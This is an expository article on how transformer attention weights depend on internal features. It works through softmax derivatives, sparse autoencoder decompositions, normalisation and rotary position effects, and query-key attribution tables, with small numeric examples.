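# Linear and directional explanations of transformer attention

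## What does a head's attention to a position depend on?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on each position available to it, as shares that sum to one. An explanation of attention identifies the properties of the text, as the network represents them, that made a share large or small. The explanation is directional if it shows only whether a property raises or lowers the share, and linear if it gives the amount of attention per unit of the property.

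### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most models that generate text keep one half of that design, a stack of layers in which each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Each layer has an attention block, with several heads running in parallel, followed by a feed-forward block that processes each position separately.

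Each position has a running vector called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128.

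Most current models normalise the vector before a head reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Some models, including Llama 2, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In both cases the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a property that makes the vector longer also slightly shrinks everything else that reaches the head. Analysts usually freeze the divisor at its value on the original input. Normalisation then reduces to a linear map plus a constant, which they can merge with the head's weights.

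The position that is gathering information is the query position, and a position it may gather from is a key position. From the normalised vector at the query position the head computes a query vector, q = W_Q x. From the normalised vector at each key position it computes a key vector, k = W_K x. The matrices W_Q and W_K come from training and stay fixed afterwards. The attention score for a pair of positions is a scaled dot product,

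s = q · k / √d,

where d is the number of entries in q and in k. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that d is 4 and the query vector is (2, 2, 0, 0). Three key positions, A, B and C, have the key vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

A function named the softmax converts the scores into attention weights, the shares of attention that the key positions receive. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

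wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

The exponentials for A, B and C are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Two positions whose scores differ by one always differ in weight by a factor of about 2.718. Positions later than the query position get a score of minus infinity, so their weight is zero.

The division by √d affects how easily attention weights change. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries produce larger scores. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that when scores are large, the softmax puts almost all the weight on the highest one and its gradients approach zero. With d at 64, leaving out the division would turn scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 16, 8 and 0, and A's weight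 would go from 0.665 to 0.9997. A weight this close to one is saturated, meaning that a small change in the score hardly changes it. Scaling makes saturation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a trained head can still produce large scores.

Finally, each key position supplies a value vector, v = W_V x. The head adds these vectors together, weighted by attention, which here gives 0.665 times A's value vector plus 0.245 times B's plus 0.090 times C's. Another matrix, W_O, maps the sum back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the vector at the query position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this computation are separable. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies and how it writes it. A property of the text can therefore strongly affect what a head copies without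 affecting its attention weights, or the reverse.

Putting the formulas for q and k into the score gives

s = x_qᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_k / √d,

where x_q and x_k are the normalised vectors at the query and key positions. The expression is bilinear: hold one of the two vectors fixed, and the score is a linear function of the other. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, build their method for explaining attention on this fact. They also note an exception. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which alter the linear maps according to where a position lies in the text, so the score then depends on positional information that neither residual vector contains. The weight has one dependence more than the score. Because the softmax divides by a sum over all the key positions, A's weight also depends on the vectors at B and C.

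### Features

Saying that attention depends on two long vectors explains little unless we can break the vectors into meaningful parts. Their individual entries are poor candidates for those parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause of such mixtures is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does limited harm as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for a property of the text, and it has a strength at each position. A feature for Zambia would have a strength of zero at most positions in most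 texts.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a set of them on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and give the standard form:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

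The first equation computes the strengths f, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The second equation multiplies each strength by its feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty on the features in use. For Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active at each position.

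The reconstruction is never perfect. Writing ε for the part it misses, b for the bias and dᵢ for the direction of feature i gives an identity that holds exactly:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε.

Adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction strengthens or weakens that feature and leaves every other term unchanged. The experiments in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) remove features this way. They subtract the chosen terms from the original residual vector instead of replacing the vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so ε remains.

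That precaution matters because ε can be large even when the published scores are excellent. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which a few very large activation entries put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers along one direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores well whatever else it misses. Their autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across models, this unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 per cent. The error also has structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear function of the activation predicts about half of it. A head can respond to structure in ε, and an account of its attention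 in terms of named features will omit that response.

The dictionary is not unique either. When Delisle and Tan retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start, only 44 to 68 per cent of the features had a close match in the other run, even after they removed the dominant direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 known features in synthetic vectors of 100 entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted features. The best design recovered 43 per cent.

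These results cast doubt on whether a direction that an analyst has named "Zambia" is a unit the model itself uses. They don't affect the arithmetic of attention, because how a head's attention responds to movement along any direction, even a random one, is still well defined.

### A feature at the head's input and a word in the prompt

By the time a head in a middle layer reads a position, earlier heads have already copied information into it from other positions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku using *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting attention heads. One head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh, although nothing about that token suggests why. When they split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, the largest came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query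 position and a Zambia feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia features at "a".

Luger and colleagues then changed the prompt and measured the attention weight rather than the model's output. The weight on "a" was 0.87 with "Ivory Coast" in the prompt, 0.08 with "Zambia" in its place, and 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. This fits their hypothesis that the head gives more weight to pairs of places that do not belong together. But the median weight for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so a mismatch with Zambia cannot be the whole reason for the 0.87.

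This case shows that "input" can mean two different things. One is the strength of the Zambia feature at "a" when the head reads it. An analyst can change that strength while holding the rest of the head's input fixed, and the formulas above then determine the new weight. The other is a property of the original tokens, such as which country the prompt names. Swapping a country's name changes the embedding at that position and what every layer between the embedding and the head computes, so many features may change together, both there and at later positions. The claim "attention to this position depends on Zambia" could refer to either meaning, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

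### Explaining the weights

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested attention layers on top of recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence. They found that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights often produced almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained component that computes them.

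Both papers took the weights as given and asked what they reveal about the prediction. Knowing how the weights affect the output does not explain what produced them. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends on a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Earlier diagrams of the model's computation, which froze the attention weights, traced this output back to the first "Sally" but could not show why the heads attended to that token rather than another.

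An answer to that second kind of question can be stronger or weaker. In the earlier example with key positions A, B and C, suppose each unit of a feature at A adds 0.1 to A's score. A directional explanation of the head would be that the attention weight on A rises as this feature grows stronger. A linear explanation would be that each further unit of the feature raises that weight by about 0.02, for up to three units above the feature's present strength.

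The linear statement gives a rate, 0.02 of attention weight per unit, and a range over which it holds, and both can be wrong. Three more units of the feature raise A's score from 2 to 2.3 and its weight from 0.665 to 0.728, which is close to that rate. Thirty units raise the score to 5 and the weight to 0.976, whereas the constant rate would predict a weight of about 1.27, which is impossible because weights cannot exceed 1. The directional statement is still true at thirty units, but it would also be true of a feature with a hundredth of the effect.

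It also matters whether an explanation concerns the score or the weight. "Each unit adds 0.1 to A's score" is a linear explanation too, and it holds as well over thirty units as over three if the divisor in the normalisation is held fixed. The weight responds nonlinearly because the softmax computes it from the scores. The explanation must also state the feature's position. A feature at A changes only A's score, but a feature at the query position can change the scores of A, B and C together, so A's weight may fall even though its score rises.

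## Which way does attention move when an input feature grows stronger?

The sensitivity of an attention weight to a feature is the derivative of the weight with respect to the feature's strength. Its sign shows whether the weight rises or falls when the feature grows very slightly stronger. A large increase in strength can move the weight the other way. Whether this can happen depends mainly on whether the feature grows at a key position, the query position, or both.

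### From scores to weights

The derivative of the softmax is easiest to find from the logarithm of a weight:

ln wⱼ = sⱼ − ln Σᵢ exp(sᵢ).

Suppose the score of position k rises slightly. The term sⱼ changes at a rate of 1 if k is j itself, and at a rate of 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the sum changes at the rate exp(sₖ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ), which is wₖ. Since the derivative of ln wⱼ equals the derivative of wⱼ divided by wⱼ, multiplying by wⱼ gives

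∂wⱼ/∂sⱼ = wⱼ(1 − wⱼ),

∂wⱼ/∂sₖ = −wⱼwₖ for any other position k.

*Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) uses these two formulas to explain why saturated attention can be hard to train. In the earlier example, key positions A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The derivatives are then:

| Score that rises | Change in A's weight | Change in B's weight | Change in C's weight |
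|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| B | −0.163 | +0.185 | −0.022 |
| C | −0.060 | −0.022 | +0.082 |

Each row sums to zero because the weights always sum to one. The table is also symmetric, so A's score affects B's weight as much as B's score affects A's weight. Gao and Pavel (2017) prove both properties for any number of scores in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. They also note that adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

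Now let a feature grow. Write u for its direction in the residual stream and t for the amount added to its strength. Write gₖ for the score gain of position k, the rate at which that position's score changes as t increases. Multiplying each score gain by the matching softmax derivative and adding up the results gives

dwⱼ/dt = wⱼgⱼ − wⱼ Σₖ wₖgₖ = wⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ).

Here ḡ is the average score gain, weighted by the attention each position currently receives. A position gains attention only if its score grows faster than this average. Gao and Pavel point out that the same matrix of derivatives appears in the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads when its payoff exceeds the population average.

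The score gains come from differentiating q · k / √d. A feature at the query position changes q at the rate W_Q u, and a feature at a key position changes k at the rate W_K u. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) derives the full derivative of an attention layer and also splits the part that acts through the attention weights into a query path and a key path. The next three derivations omit rotary position embeddings and treat the normalisation divisor as constant, so that W_Q and W_K can absorb it.

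### A feature at one key position

When the feature grows only at key position j and the query vector stays fixed, one score changes and the rest do not. The score gain is

g = q · (W_K u) / √d,

which does not depend on t. The average gain is wⱼg, so the slope of the weight is wⱼ(1 − wⱼ)g and has the same sign as g.

The same holds for a step of any size. Dividing wⱼ by the combined weight of all the other positions gives the odds of j, exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of the other exponentials. That sum does not change. Adding t units of the feature therefore multiplies the odds by exp(gt), and the logarithm of the odds is a straight line in t:

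ln(wⱼ / (1 − wⱼ)) = (its starting value) + gt.

Solving for wⱼ gives the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always increases, from zero to one. If g is positive, attention to j rises whenever the feature increases. Attention to the other positions falls by the same factor for each, so their shares relative to one another stay the same.

The derivative predicts the direction of a change in weight more reliably than its size. If a feature at B adds 1 to B's score, the derivative predicts that B's weight will rise by 0.185. The exponentials become 7.389, 7.389 and 1, and the weight actually rises by 0.224, from 0.2447 to 0.4683. Subtracting 1 from B's score lowers the weight by only 0.138. B's weight follows a logistic curve, which is steepest at a weight of one half, where its slope is 0.25 per unit of score. B starts below that point, so the curve steepens as B's weight rises toward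 one half and flattens as it falls.

A linear statement about the odds would hold over the whole range, but it gives little information about the amount of attention. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) raises the same problem for statistical models of social networks, in which a softmax gives the probability that a person forms or drops each possible tie. A coefficient in such a model has a constant effect on the log of a probability ratio but can correspond to very different changes in probability. In attention, adding one unit to the score raises a weight of 0.245 to 0.468, but it raises a weight of 0.001 only to 0.0027 and one of 0.99 only to 0.996.

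The sign of g also depends on the query. Suppose each unit of a feature changes B's key vector by (1, −2, 0, 0). With the example's query vector, (2, 2, 0, 0), the dot product is −2 and the score gain is −1, so strengthening the feature moves attention away from B. With the query vector (3, 1, 0, 0), the dot product is 1 and the score gain is +0.5, so strengthening the same feature at the same position moves attention toward B. A directional explanation such as "This head attends to positions with feature X" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the queries for which it holds.

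### A feature at the query position

When the feature grows at the query position, every score can change at once. The score gain of position k is

gₖ = (W_Q u) · k / √d,

where k on the right is that position's key vector. These gains usually differ from one position to the next, and the slope wⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ) can be negative even when gⱼ is positive.

*SUS backprop* (Pankov and Harik, 2025) gives a geometric version of this result. The derivative of the weight on j with respect to the query is wⱼ times the difference between j's key and the attention-weighted average of all the keys. The paper omits the division by √d, which does not affect the sign. Attention to j therefore rises if strengthening the feature raises the query's dot product with j's key more than its dot product with the average key. If the dot products with all the keys rise equally, attention to j does not change. If one position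 already has all the attention, its key is the average and the derivative is zero, as *Echo* (2026) proves.

Social scientists use the same formula in multinomial logit, a regression model that assigns probabilities to several outcomes with a softmax. Rodríguez, in *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, fits one to 1987 data on 1,717 young men who were in school, at home or working. The model controls for education and work experience, and its coefficients for being Black, which correspond to score gains, are 0 for school, 0.81 for home and 0.31 for work. Although the coefficient for work is positive, the model's probability of working is about four percentage points lower for Black men, because the score for being at home rises by much more. With the average probabilities that Rodríguez reports for non-Black men, 0.17 for home and 0.77 for work, the weighted average gain is about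 0.375, which is more than the gain for work. *Multinomial regression tables*, in the documentation for the statistics package spicy, describes reading the direction of an effect from the sign of its coefficient as the most common mistake with these models. It adds that the direction can change along the range of a single predictor.

For attention, that change of direction can happen only once. As the feature grows, attention moves towards the positions with the largest score gains, and this pushes up the average gain that every position has to exceed. Differentiating ḡ gives

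dḡ/dt = Σₖ wₖ(gₖ − ḡ)²,

which is the variance of the score gains and so cannot be negative. The derivative of ln wⱼ is gⱼ − ḡ. Since gⱼ is constant and ḡ never decreases, this derivative can only stay the same or fall as t increases. In mathematical terms, the logarithm of the weight is concave in the step. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, proves the underlying fact in the notation of attention, namely that the logarithm of the summed exponentials is a convex function of the scores. A concave function can rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise.

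The example shows a reversal. Suppose each unit of a feature changes the query vector by (2, −2, 4, 0). The dot products of this change with the key vectors of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 4. Dividing by 2 gives score gains of 0, 1 and 2 per unit of the feature.

| Units added | Scores of A, B, C | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.425 |
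| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.575 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 1.851 |

B's score rises by 1 at every step. Its weight rises while the average gain is below 1, peaks when the average reaches 1, and then falls, ending at less than half its starting value. The initial slope of B's weight is 0.245 × (1 − 0.425), or about 0.141 per unit. This slope correctly predicts that attention to B rises for a small increase in the feature, but it gives the wrong direction for any step of more than two units.

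The weights on A and C never reverse direction, because the average gain can't exceed C's, which is the largest, or fall below A's, which is the smallest. In general, the weight on a position moves in only one direction if its score gain is the largest or the smallest among the positions available to the query. The weight on any position with a gain in between peaks once along the line. If that peak comes before the starting point, strengthening the feature only lowers the weight. With just two key positions, neither has an intermediate gain, and each weight is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

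The argument assumes only that each score changes at a constant rate, so it also applies when an analyst strengthens a feature at several key positions at once and leaves the query unchanged.

### A feature on both sides

When a position attends to itself, its residual vector supplies both the query and the key, and a feature that grows there changes both. The score for attending to itself becomes

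s(t) = s(0) + t · [q · (W_K u) + (W_Q u) · k] / √d + t² · (W_Q u) · (W_K u) / √d.

The term in t contains both paths, through the key and through the query. The term in t² comes from multiplying the strengthened query by the strengthened key. It contributes nothing to the derivative at t = 0, but it dominates for large steps.

Suppose that C is the query position, and that each unit of a feature adds (0, 0, 0, −2) to C's query vector and (1, 1, 0, 1) to its key vector. The scores of A and B stay at 2 and 1, because their key vectors have a zero in the fourth entry. With t units of the feature, C's score is 2t − t², which is 0, 1, 0 and −3 at 0, 1, 2 and 3 units. The attention weight on C therefore rises from 0.090 to 0.212, then falls to 0.090 and 0.005.

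A weight can also fall and then rise as the feature grows stronger. If each unit instead adds (0, 0, 0, 2) to the query vector and (−1, −1, 0, 1) to the key vector, C's score is t² − 2t. Its weight falls from 0.090 to 0.035 at one unit, then rises to 0.665 at three units. A feature present only at the query position could not produce this pattern, because once a weight starts to fall, strengthening the feature further only lowers it more.

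If the squared term is negative, the weight the position gives itself can reverse at most once, from rising to falling, because its log-odds are concave. If the squared term is positive, that limit no longer holds. For example, suppose a position's score for itself is t² and its scores for two other positions are 3t and −3t. The weight it gives itself is 0.98 at t = −4, 0.10 at −1.5, 0.33 at 0, 0.10 at 1.5 and 0.98 at 4, so it reverses three times.

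O'Desky's results show that any head can produce both kinds of squared term. In all 9,512 heads of fourteen language models, the squared term depends on twice as many independent directions as the query vector has entries. Exactly half of these directions make it positive and half make it negative. O'Desky proves that this balance follows from the way a head combines W_Q and W_K, for almost any values of the two matrices, as long as the residual stream has at least twice as many dimensions as the head. Every head therefore has negative directions, which undercuts Migliarini's earlier hypothesis that they explain the "self-suppressing" behaviour of one GPT-2 head. Their presence alone can't distinguish that head from the others. The count also doesn't determine the sign for a given feature, so an analyst has to compute (W_Q u) · (W_K u) to find it.

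A squared term also appears between different positions if a feature grows at both together. For example, strengthening a topic feature throughout a passage changes the query and all the keys, so every score is quadratic in t.

### How normalisation can reverse the sign

All of these results assume that the divisor stays fixed. In a running model, it changes as the feature grows, sometimes enough to reverse the direction in which attention moves.

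Take root-mean-square normalisation and a feature at a key position. Let x now stand for the residual vector before normalisation and r for its root mean square. With the query fixed, the score is s = p · x / r, where p = W_Kᵀq / √d is the direction along which this query reads the key position. (The learned rescaling of each entry can go into W_K, and the formula assumes that the head adds no constant to its keys.) As the feature grows, p · x changes at the rate p · u, while r changes in proportion to its size at the rate (x · u) / ‖x‖². The quotient rule then gives

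ds/dt = (p · u) / r − s · (x · u) / ‖x‖².

The first term is the score gain with a frozen divisor. The second is the shrinkage of the existing score as the vector gets longer. A positive frozen gain becomes a true decrease when

s · (x · u) / ‖x‖² > (p · u) / r.

A reversal of this kind happens when the cosine between u and p is positive but smaller than the cosine between x and p times the cosine between x and u. This typically occurs when a position already has a high score and the feature overlaps strongly with what is already in the vector but matches this query only weakly.

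A vector with two entries can show this. Let x be (3, 3), so that r is 3, and let p be (0.2, 1.8). The score is (0.6 + 5.4) / 3 = 2, the same as A's in the example. The feature's direction is (1, 0), so adding one unit of it changes x to (4, 3). With r frozen at 3, the score would rise to 2.067 and A's weight would go from 0.665 to 0.680. But r actually rises to 3.536, so the score falls to 1.754 and the weight to 0.608.

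*Transforming Rank* (2026) describes the difference between the frozen and the full calculation as a projection. The derivative of root-mean-square normalisation rescales a small change and removes the part of it that points along the current vector. The frozen calculation holds the scale constant, so it rescales the change without removing anything. The mean subtraction in layer normalisation removes a second, fixed direction. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) proves the projection formula and bounds its error in proportion to the squared size of the change divided by the squared length of the vector.

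The shrinkage is small for most features. If a feature accounts for 1 per cent of a vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, doubling its strength lengthens the vector by about 1.5 per cent. The sign can then reverse only if the frozen gain was already close to zero. The shrinkage is larger for directions that dominate the vector, such as the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found in ten models.

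Over large steps, normalisation removes the guarantee that held for a feature at one key position. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that normalised vectors all lie on an ellipsoid, so a straight-line change in the residual stream becomes a curved path at the head's input. The score can't grow without limit and may reverse direction. For a feature at one key position it reverses at most once, because the sign of its slope depends on an expression linear in t. With p equal to (1.8, 0.2) in the two-entry example, the score rises from 2 to a peak of 2.56 at 24 units and then falls towards 2.55, a reversal far too small to matter there.

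At the query position the effect is different, since one divisor scales all the scores together. The slope of the weight on j becomes

wⱼ[(gⱼ − ḡ) − ρ(sⱼ − s̄)],

where ρ is (x · u) / ‖x‖² for the query position's vector and s̄ is the attention-weighted average score. When ρ is positive, attention becomes flatter: positions with above-average scores lose weight and the others gain it. This happens even if the head does not read the feature at all, meaning that every gₖ is zero. If such a feature lengthens the query position's vector enough to shrink all scores by a tenth, the weights on A, B and C go from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.636, 0.259 and 0.105. The concavity argument no longer applies here because the scores have stopped changing at a constant rate.

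### How rotary encoding makes the direction depend on distance

*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use rotary position embedding. The method divides the entries of the query and key vectors into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before taking the dot product, it rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. Only the difference between the query's and key's rotations affects the dot product, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

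At any one distance, rotary encoding just inserts a fixed rotation between W_Q and W_K. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* writes the score in this form and shows how to include the constants that some models add to their queries and keys. The score is still linear in a feature at the key position, and everything derived above still holds. What changes is the score gain, which takes a different value at each distance. For a feature at a key position m tokens back it is

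g(m) = (1/√d) Σ_c |q_c| |z_c| cos(mθ_c + φ_c).

The sum is over pairs c, where |q_c| is the length of the query's arrow and |z_c| is the length of the arrow that one unit of the feature adds to the key. The angle between these arrows before rotation is φ_c, and θ_c is the pair's rotation per token.

When a feature acts through a single pair, the same feature and query vector can attract attention at some distances and repel it at others. For example, let φ = 0 and let the lengths make the gain exactly 1 at distance zero. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, so the gain is 0.54 one token back, −0.42 two tokens back, −0.99 three tokens back and 0.96 six tokens back. The slowest pair, in a head with 128 entries and the common base of 10,000 (a constant that sets the range of rotation speeds), needs about 13,600 tokens to make a quarter turn. A feature that acts through it alone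 attracts attention at any shorter distance.

Most features presumably act through many pairs at once, in which case no simple rule about distance applies. *LLM Biases* (2026) compares two positions with identical key vectors at different distances from the query. It finds that which one rotary encoding favours depends both on distance and on the lengths and angles of the arrows, which come from the content of the text.

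*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calculates an average version of the effect. It assumes that the vectors' entries are independent and identically distributed, and compares a key that resembles the query with a random key. The similar key's expected advantage is proportional to the sum of cos(mθ_c) over all pairs. This sum tends to shrink with distance, and if the base is small enough, it becomes negative. The similar key then scores lower on average than the random one. The paper calculates that keeping the sum positive over 4,096 tokens requires a base of about 27,000. Llama 2 has a context of that length but uses a base of 10,000.

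Men and colleagues stress that the bound is not strict, since information can also travel through several layers. The entries of trained vectors are also unlikely to be independent. They trained a model with two billion parameters on contexts of 4,096 tokens with a base of only 100, and it could retrieve information from roughly the last 500 tokens. This result fits the prediction about attention scores, but they measured the model's output rather than the scores.

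Other designs limit the dependence on distance. Some models rotate only part of each vector, and *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the unrotated entries add a term to the score that does not depend on position. A feature that acts only through those entries has the same score gain at every distance. In ALiBi, an alternative that O'Desky also analyses, the head lowers each score by a penalty proportional to distance. This reduces attention to distant positions but does not change any feature's score gain.

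Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose a variant of rotary encoding in which content sets only the lengths of the arrows and position sets only their angles. On a task that required finding a character at a given offset from another character, small models chose the right character 11 per cent of the time with standard rotary encoding and 95 per cent of the time with the variant. This is also a measurement of the models' output. The variant has a drawback for explanations of attention, because it computes the lengths with a nonlinear function of the query and key entries, so the score is no longer linear in a feature at the key position.

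### How far each direction holds

The table gives the step sizes for which the sign of the slope at the starting point reliably predicts which way attention moves. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the normalisation is frozen and the distance between the positions is fixed.

| Where the feature grows | Which weight | Does the initial direction hold for every step size? |
|---|---|---|
| One key position | That position or any rival | Yes |
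| Query position | The position with the largest or smallest score gain | Yes |
| Query position | A position with a gain in between, weight rising at the start | For decreases in the feature, yes; for increases, only near the starting point |
| Query position | A position with a gain in between, weight falling at the start | For increases in the feature, yes; for decreases, only near the starting point |
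| Query and key together, as when a position attends to itself | That position | Only near the starting point, except that a falling weight keeps falling as the feature grows if the squared term is negative |
| Any of these, with normalisation recalculated | Any | Only near the starting point, and the initial sign may differ from the frozen one |
| Any of these, with rotary encoding | Any | As in the matching row, but only for the distances at which the analyst computed the score gains |

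## Which features account for the attention score?

A score gain measures how a score would change if one feature grew, but not which features produced the score on the original text, where dozens may be active at both positions. Because the score is bilinear, it splits exactly into a sum of terms, each pairing one part of the query position's vector with one part of the key position's vector. Kamath and colleagues call these terms query-key attributions and used them to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

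### Multiplying out the score

A sparse autoencoder splits the residual vector at each position into a bias, the active features and an error. With the normalisation divisor frozen, the query vector splits the same way:

q = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_b + q_ε.

Here qᵢ is the strength of feature i multiplied by W_Q dᵢ, where W_Q has absorbed the normalisation. The part q_ε comes from the error, and q_b comes from the bias together with any constants that the normalisation or the head adds. The key vector splits into k₁, k₂ and so on in the same way. Substituting both sums into the dot product gives

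s = (1/√d) Σₐ Σ_c qₐ · k_c,

where a runs over every part of the query vector and c over every part of the key vector. If 80 features are active at each position, the lower of He and colleagues' two targets for Qwen3-1.7B, there are 82 × 82 = 6,724 terms. Kamath and colleagues list them in order of size and read from the top.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes each feature pair's term in the attention score as the product of the two features' strengths and a constant, (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ) / √d. The constant depends only on the head's weights and the two features' directions, so an analyst can compute it without running the model. With rotary encoding, each distance between the positions has its own constant.

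The terms would still add up exactly to the score if the dictionary's directions were random, because the error term absorbs whatever the dictionary misses. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. The exact sum depends on holding the normalisation's divisor fixed rather than differentiating through it. The full derivative of root-mean-square normalisation removes the part of a change that points along the current vector, so it maps the current vector itself to zero. If the head adds no constants of its own, terms computed with the full derivative would add up to zero.

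### Two features on each side

Take key position A from the earlier example, where the query vector is (2, 2, 0, 0), A's key vector is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the score is 2. Suppose that features F and G are active at the query position and features M and N at A, and that the vectors split as follows:

| Part of the query vector | Value | Part of A's key vector | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | (2, 0, 0, 0) | M | (1.2, 0, 0, 0) |
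| G | (0, 1, 1, 0) | N | (−0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Bias | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Bias | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Error | (0, 0, −1, 0) | Error | (0, 0.2, −0.6, 0) |

Taking the dot product of each query part with each key part, and dividing by √4, gives sixteen terms:

| | M | N | Key bias | Key error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| G | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Query bias | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
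| Query error | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The pair F and M contributes most of the score, while the pair F and N lowers it. The four pairs of named features account for 1.5 of the 2 units. The seven terms that involve an error add up to −0.1, but two of them are as large as 0.3 and cancel each other. The error terms can therefore have a small total even when they include sizeable interactions that the dictionary's features don't capture.

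Holding the query fixed turns the table into a linear explanation of the key side. If M has a strength of 4 at A and N has a strength of 2, dividing the column totals by these strengths gives

s = 0.4 + 0.3 × (strength of M) + 0.2 × (strength of N),

where 0.4 comes from the key bias and the key error. The coefficients 0.3 and 0.2 are the score gains of the two features. Doubling M to 8 would raise the score to 3.2. The row totals explain the query side in the same way when the key stays fixed.

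The table also shows how much such an explanation depends on the side that stays fixed. Removing F from the query position removes its row, so M's column then adds up to 0 and N's to 0.8. As a result, M's score gain falls from 0.3 to 0, while N's doubles to 0.4. An analyst also can't add effects across the two sides. Removing F lowers the score by 1.0 and removing M lowers it by 1.2, but removing both lowers it by only 1.0, because both totals include the F–M term.

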